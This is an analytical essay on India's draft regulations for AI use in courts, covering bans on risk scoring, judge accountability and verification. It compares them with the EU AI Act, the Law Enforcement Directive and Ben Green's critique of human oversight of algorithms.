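Indian courts already use AI. National Law University Jodhpur, in its comments on the draft, dates the Supreme Court's translation tool to 2019 and SUPACE, the court's research assistant, to 2021. Jagran reports that Kerala's High Court has made AI transcription of witness evidence compulsory across the state. The draft would give officials a year to review tools already in use.

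### The judge answers for the tool

Regulation 4 sets out what the draft calls human primacy. AI must remain "strictly subservient to human judgment and judicial authority" and may only assist, while judicial officers alone decide questions of law and fact. China's 2022 opinion similarly bars AI from deciding in a judge's place.

Regulation 8 makes the officer who decides with AI's help "exclusively" accountable for the decision. The officer cannot avoid accountability by blaming the tool's output, the opacity of a "black box", or a hallucination. The draft uses "hallucination" to mean false or unsupported output, such as an invented precedent. Under this rule, the Andhra Pradesh judge who believed four invented rulings were real could not have used that belief to excuse a plainly wrong decision.

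This helps a person in jail, who would always have a named official to challenge. But "exclusively" goes too far, because if a committee approves a research tool that often presents overruled cases as current, the committee shares the fault with a judge who relies on it. The draft does require documented lines of accountability for each tool and contracts that divide liability between the court and the supplier, and it makes suppliers protect the court against claims over defects. None of this lets a prisoner make the committee or the supplier explain its choices, so the judge could still end up in Elish's moral crumple zone.

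Officers must take reasonable care to verify AI output before using it, but a more surprising exception in Regulation 8(3) lets the responsible officer skip this check "for reasons to be recorded in writing". The draft doesn't list acceptable reasons, and a busy court could easily find one. In *Bail can't be based on probability scores* (2026), Jha reported that a speaker at a legal conference in November put India's pending cases at more than 60 million. A magistrate who hears 60 bail applications in a six-hour day has six minutes for each, and could truthfully record lack of time as the reason for skipping the check.

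A recorded reason for skipping the check is better than skipping it silently, because a lawyer can challenge the reason on appeal. The exception also would not protect an order that relies on invented rulings, since the Supreme Court held in the July insolvency case that such an order is no decision at all. Still, the exception conflicts with the draft's own definition of a human in the loop, which makes human verification mandatory. The committee should at least remove the exception for bail and sentencing, because a judge should, at a minimum, read the cited rulings before jailing someone.

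### Permitted and prohibited uses

Regulation 19 lists eleven permitted uses of AI. One covers legal research, finding precedents, verifying citations and summarising documents. Others cover translation, transcription and scheduling. Each use needs prior written approval from the responsible judicial body, and officers must be nominated to supervise the tool and verify its output. The list is illustrative, so the same body can approve further uses if it records its reasons.

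Regulation 20 contains nine prohibitions, five of which matter most for decisions about liberty:

- A court may not reach any outcome through an algorithm alone, or solely on the basis of AI-generated material.
- AI may not adjudicate or sentence without a human in the loop, and the judge must treat its output on those questions as advice and evaluate it independently.
- Courts may not use AI for risk scoring "for any purpose", including flight risk, reoffending, eligibility for bail and the credibility of witnesses.
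- They may not use AI to predict or infer the future conduct of an accused person, a witness or anyone else in the case.
- They may not use an undisclosed, opaque or unexplainable system where it may materially affect someone's rights or liberty.

A chief justice can relax most of the regulations for a particular court or tool, but not these prohibitions. Anyone harmed by a prohibited use can apply to the court where it happened, which must hear the application and make an appropriate order. A person harmed by a permitted use, such as research that missed a crucial ruling, would have to rely on an ordinary appeal or another existing remedy.

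The ban on deciding by algorithm "alone" is much weaker than the ban on scoring. Suppose a program rates Martin, the roofer in the invented burglary case, a high flight risk. If the law banned only decisions made by algorithm alone, a judge could glance at the police report, follow the rating and say that she had considered both. Martin's lawyer would find that very hard to disprove. Under a ban on scoring, the lawyer would only need to show that the court used the score.

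Outside scoring and prediction, Indian judges would mostly work under the weaker rule. A program that proposes ten months in prison for Zhao, the scooter thief in the invented Chinese case, does not estimate how Zhao will behave. Regulation 20 treats output about sentencing as advice, which implies that judges may receive it. Regulation 16 forbids "dispute-outcome prediction", but a supplier could argue that its program proposes a sentence rather than predicting one. The committee should decide whether the ban covers such programs before a court buys one.

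### The limits and cost of the scoring ban

The ban applies only to AI, which the draft defines as a machine-based system that "infers, learns, and generates" predictions and other output from data. The Public Safety Assessment used in Wisconsin and Utah is a fixed points sheet that does not learn, and a clerk could add up the points by hand. The definition also mentions algorithms and software, so a judge might apply the ban if a computer adds the points, but probably not if a clerk does. Kyle, the invented bicycle thief, would get the same score either way, so if it is wrong to jail him because of how people with similar records behaved, it should be wrong in both cases.

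The draft also covers only courts and tribunals. In India, prison authorities and state governments usually decide on parole, so a state could adopt a parole rule like Louisiana's without breaching regulation 20. A police officer could also consult a risk score before opposing bail, then give the judge only the conclusion.

The ban also has a drawback, because judges will still make predictions when they decide bail. About three-quarters of India's prisoners were awaiting trial in 2022, according to the National Crime Records Bureau, so even a modest shift towards release would affect many people. In an experiment in Utah, judges who saw a score demanded cash bail less often. Indian courts could not run a similar experiment under the draft, because it allows testing in a closed environment but not the use of test results in real decisions.

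Supporters of the ban can reply that results from Utah are weak evidence about India, where the laws, police and records are different. A tool trained on Indian arrest data could also learn from biased policing, as critics say American tools do. Those are good reasons not to import a score, but they would not justify banning an Indian tool that had passed careful tests. Justifying a permanent ban requires a further argument, for instance that no one should lose their liberty because of what similar people did, although judges also base decisions on how groups of people behave.

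### The lawyers' objections

The Supreme Court Advocates-on-Record Association (SCAORA), which represents lawyers licensed to file cases in the Supreme Court, wants a more cautious approach. According to LiveLaw, it told the committee that courts should not use AI in work that directly affects litigants until adequate safeguards exist.

SCAORA's main complaint is that the draft holds judges fully accountable for using systems whose workings nobody can understand, without explaining how anyone could enforce that accountability. It calls this the "black box paradox". Regulation 7 requires AI to be explainable but also allows opaque systems under "heightened scrutiny". SCAORA wants them banned from high-risk work.

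Regulation 20 already contains such a ban where liberty is at stake, so this objection is weaker than it seems. However, a research tool used for Martin's bail hearing may materially affect his liberty, because an overlooked ruling can keep him in jail. If SCAORA is right that current AI cannot genuinely explain its output, regulation 20 prohibits much of the research that regulation 19 permits.

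The draft's definition of explainability does not solve this. A system qualifies if it can give an understandable account of the factors, weightings and process behind its output. A language model can write such an account on request, but the account may not be true. For research tools, a more useful test would be whether the judge can open the original rulings and check the answer against them. A risk score can't be checked this way, because no document shows whether Martin will come to court.

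SCAORA also objects to the line between judicial and administrative work. Regulation 19 permits AI to prioritise cases, and under regulation 8 nobody has to verify each output of an administrative tool that officials have certified as reliable. But if a program puts Martin's bail application at the bottom of the list, he stays in jail even though no judge has refused him bail. The committee could exclude applications for release from automated prioritisation or set a fixed deadline for hearing them.

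The association also warns that overworked judges and staff may increasingly defer to machines. The trials in Wisconsin and Utah found only modest deference to scores, but they are poor evidence about Indian courts, which have much larger backlogs.

SCAORA wants less regulation on one point, the draft's requirement that lawyers declare whenever they used AI to prepare a document. According to Bar and Bench's *SCAORA seeks removal of mandatory AI disclosure requirement for lawyers*, the association calls this impractical and fears that it could influence the judge. It proposes that lawyers instead certify that they have personally verified every precedent and statute they cite. This is a better rule for catching invented precedents, because a lawyer can disclose the use of AI without checking anything. A false certificate would also give the court a clear ground for punishing the lawyer.

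The rules also face a constitutional objection. Article 145 of India's Constitution lets the Supreme Court make rules for its own procedure, but SCAORA argues that it gives the court no power to bind the High Courts, which make their own. Leaving each High Court's chief justice to bring the rules into force may avoid part of this problem, but it also means that a High Court might never do so.

### Chandrachud's five tests

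On 28 November 2026, D.Y. Chandrachud, a former Chief Justice of India, proposed five tests for AI in courts at the same conference where the backlog came up. As Jha reports them, a court should:

1. keep judicial decisions under human control
2. use no AI probability scores in matters of personal liberty
3. tell litigants whenever it uses AI in their case
4. make sure that the technology reaches people without digital access
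5. protect sensitive court data in secure systems and sovereign databases.

Chandrachud said that a tool "deserves a place in the courtroom" if, and only if, it passes all five.

The draft has a provision for each of the five tests, although it is less strict in places. The third test would matter a great deal to Martin, because he cannot question research he has never heard about. None of the tests concerns accuracy, so a research program could keep the judge in control, inform both sides, work on a cheap phone, store its data in India and still miss half of the relevant rulings. The draft is better on accuracy, because it requires an assessment of errors and bias before approval and an audit at least once a year. However, the court must do the audits itself and is not allowed to share source code or data with outside auditors, so a defence expert would have difficulty checking the results.

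### How the EU classifies court tools

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, bans a few uses of AI and imposes duties on others that it calls high-risk. Annex III lists the high-risk uses. Point 8 covers systems that courts use to help with "researching and interpreting facts and the law" and applying the law to a particular case. It also covers similar tools used in alternative dispute resolution, such as arbitration.

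Recital 61 gives possible bias, errors and opacity as the reasons. A recital explains a law's purpose but does not create duties. Recital 61 also says that AI may support judges but "the final decision-making must remain a human-driven activity". It excludes purely administrative tools that do not affect individual cases, such as software that removes names from judgments.

Article 6(3) exempts some tools on the list. A tool is not high-risk if it poses no significant risk to health, safety or fundamental rights, which includes not materially influencing a decision. It must also do one of four limited jobs:

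- a narrow procedural task
- improving the result of work that a person has already finished
- detecting departures from earlier patterns of decisions, without replacing or influencing a completed human assessment unless a person properly reviews it
- a task that only prepares for a later assessment.

The exemption never covers a tool that profiles people, that is, uses personal data to evaluate or predict things about them. A program that predicts whether Martin will abscond profiles him, so it cannot qualify.

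A plain search engine for precedents might qualify as preparation, since Recital 53 mentions searching and indexing files as examples. But if the search determines which ten rulings a judge sees, it can influence the result, as the example of the missing 2019 ruling showed. The case for an exemption is weaker if the tool also ranks rulings by how well they fit Martin's facts, and weaker still if it drafts reasons for refusing him bail. The European Commission's *Administration of justice and democratic processes* gives a clear example of a high-risk system, one that analyses a case, identifies the relevant law and precedents, and drafts a judgment.

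Warnings about unusual sentences, like the warnings used in China, raise a similar difficulty. A tool may be exempt if a court's researchers use it to check last year's sentences for departures from the norm. But if the warning arrives while the judge is still drafting, it can influence a decision she has not yet made.

The company that makes a tool initially decides whether the exemption applies, and must document its reasoning. That gives the company an incentive to describe its product as a simple search engine. The Commission published draft guidelines on high-risk classification in May 2026 to help companies and national regulators. The guidelines are not binding, as the law firm Addleshaw Goddard points out, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the law authoritatively.

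### The duty of human oversight

Makers of high-risk systems have to manage risks, test accuracy and keep technical records, among other duties. Article 14 also requires them to design each system so that people can effectively oversee it while it is in use. Those people must be able to understand what the system can and cannot do, notice malfunctions, interpret its output correctly, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system. They must also stay aware of automation bias, which the Act mentions by name.

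Under Article 26, the court or agency that uses the system must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and must generally tell the person affected about the system. If a decision based on the system's output has legal effects, Article 86 gives that person a right to an explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision.

This is more demanding than requiring a person to sign the order. A judge who was forbidden to depart from a score would not have the authority that Article 26 requires. But the Act doesn't specify how much time a judge needs for each case, or how many of the system's mistakes she should be able to catch.

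These duties are not yet in force. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them from 2 August 2026. For the uses in Annex III, they now start on 2 December 2027, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026). The Act as adopted in 2024 gave public authorities until August 2030 to bring older systems into compliance, so a court that buys a tool before the start date may have extra time.

### "Solely automated" decisions

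An older EU law, the Law Enforcement Directive of 2016, also limits automation in criminal justice. It governs personal data held by police, prosecutors, prisons and criminal courts. Article 11 requires member states to prohibit decisions based "solely" on automated processing if they have an adverse legal effect on a person or significantly affect them. A state may allow such decisions by law if it provides safeguards, including at least the right to obtain human intervention.

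Article 11 is stricter than the AI Act in one respect, because it applies to automated processing of any kind, whether the program learned its weights or a person set them. The AI Act generally leaves out software that only follows rules written by people, so it may not cover a fixed points sheet, and India's ban may not either.

Under Louisiana's parole rule, a moderate rating kept Calvin Alexander from a hearing, and nobody considered whether the rating was right about him. Under the article, a European state could not copy that rule without giving prisoners like him a right to human intervention. The directive's recitals connect this right with a chance to give one's view and challenge the decision, so a clerk who only confirmed that the rating was "moderate" would hardly be enough.

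The weakness is again the word "solely". If a prison officer signs every refusal, the state can say that a person decided. The Court of Justice read a similar provision broadly in a 2023 case about the German credit agency Schufa. It held that producing a credit score can itself be an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on the score. By the same reasoning, a risk rating could count as the decision if parole boards nearly always follow it. But the ruling concerned the EU's general data protection law, and a government could argue that it does not extend to criminal justice.

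### A search tool and a score

Suppose Martin's judge wants to use two programs. One finds rulings about bail for people with no fixed address, and the other uses Martin's record to estimate how likely he is to abscond or reoffend.

| | India's draft | EU law |
|---|---|---|
| Program that finds bail rulings | Permitted with written approval | Permitted, and either high-risk or exempt |
| Program that scores Martin | Prohibited if it counts as AI | High-risk if it counts as AI, and prohibited in some forms |
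| Who clears the program first | A committee of judges or a central body | Usually its maker, with regulators able to intervene |
| What Martin learns | The court must disclose AI that materially assists it | The user must generally disclose high-risk AI |
| When the rules start | No date set | December 2027 for high-risk duties |

India could be stricter than the European Union on research. Its courts would need approval to use a search program and would have to tell the parties if the program materially assisted. A European court might not have to do either if the program was exempt.

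India's rule on scores is stricter and simpler than the EU's. The EU's narrower ban, in force since February 2025 under Article 5 of the AI Act, covers AI that relies solely on profiling or personality traits to predict whether someone will commit a crime. A prediction that Martin will miss court falls outside the ban, unless missing court is itself a crime. A prediction that he will reoffend comes closer to being banned. The program's maker would probably argue that it also uses objective facts, such as his convictions, and a court would have to decide whether that exempts it. If the program is lawful, the judge can use it, but the high-risk duties will apply.

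India's approach is easier to enforce, since a court only has to establish that someone used an AI score. The EU's approach lets courts use a tool that proves better than unaided judges, but its protection depends on whether people can supervise the tool in practice.

### Ben Green's criticism of human oversight

Ben Green, an American scholar of technology policy, doubts that they can. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), he examined 41 policies on human oversight. Some restricted solely automated decisions, some emphasised the official's discretion to depart from the algorithm, and some required "meaningful" human input.

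Green argues that the research does not support any of these approaches, because people are generally unable to do what the policies require. They struggle to judge how good an algorithm's advice is, and their overrides often make decisions worse. He also thinks the policies do harm, because a government can more easily adopt a flawed or controversial algorithm when a person is supposed to catch its mistakes. When something goes wrong, the blame can fall on the front-line official rather than on the agency that chose the algorithm and the company that sold it.

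Green instead proposes institutional oversight in two stages. An agency would first have to justify using an algorithm for the decision at all, and show evidence that its proposed form of human oversight works. The public or its representatives would then review that justification, and the agency could proceed only if they approved.

One reply is that Article 14 goes further than the policies Green examined, since it requires understanding, training and a real power to override. Johann Laux, a legal scholar who has studied the Act, accepts that human overseers are unreliable and proposes institutions designed to allow for their failures. But Article 14 does not meet Green's demand for evidence. A company can prove that the override button works without proving that judges press it at the right time. Regulators could ask for a test in which practising judges decide simulated cases, some with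 deliberately wrong scores. If most judges miss the mistakes, adding more training to the manual is not enough.

Another reply is that people are more capable than Green suggests. Dane County's commissioners needlessly required cash bail in fewer cases than the tool would have, and a few judges in the mid-Atlantic city did better than the program there. Some human judgement is therefore worth keeping. But most of the mid-Atlantic judges did worse than the program, which partly supports Green. A law cannot assume that every defendant will get one of the few who did better.

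Human oversight may also be worth having even if it does not make decisions more accurate. Martin still needs someone who can read his hospital letter and release him. Green's argument does not require removing the judge, but it does mean that the government should have to show that the score is fit for use even when a judge oversees it.

India's draft partly avoids the criticism by banning AI scores, since judges do not have to supervise scores they never receive. For other tools, Regulation 16 creates a presumption in favour of responsible adoption and puts the burden on anyone who restricts or refuses a tool to give written reasons. The required impact assessment softens this, but Green would require the court to prove, before it adopts a tool, that judges can supervise it.

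His criticism is weaker for precedent search, because a judge can check a cited ruling far more easily than a risk score. That is a good reason to regulate precedent search and risk scoring differently, as India does.

Public approval is the less convincing half of Green's proposal, since Louisiana's elected legislature approved the state's parole rule. Requiring evidence would have helped Alexander more, because the state would have had to justify using the tool for parole and show that someone could correct the tool's mistakes.
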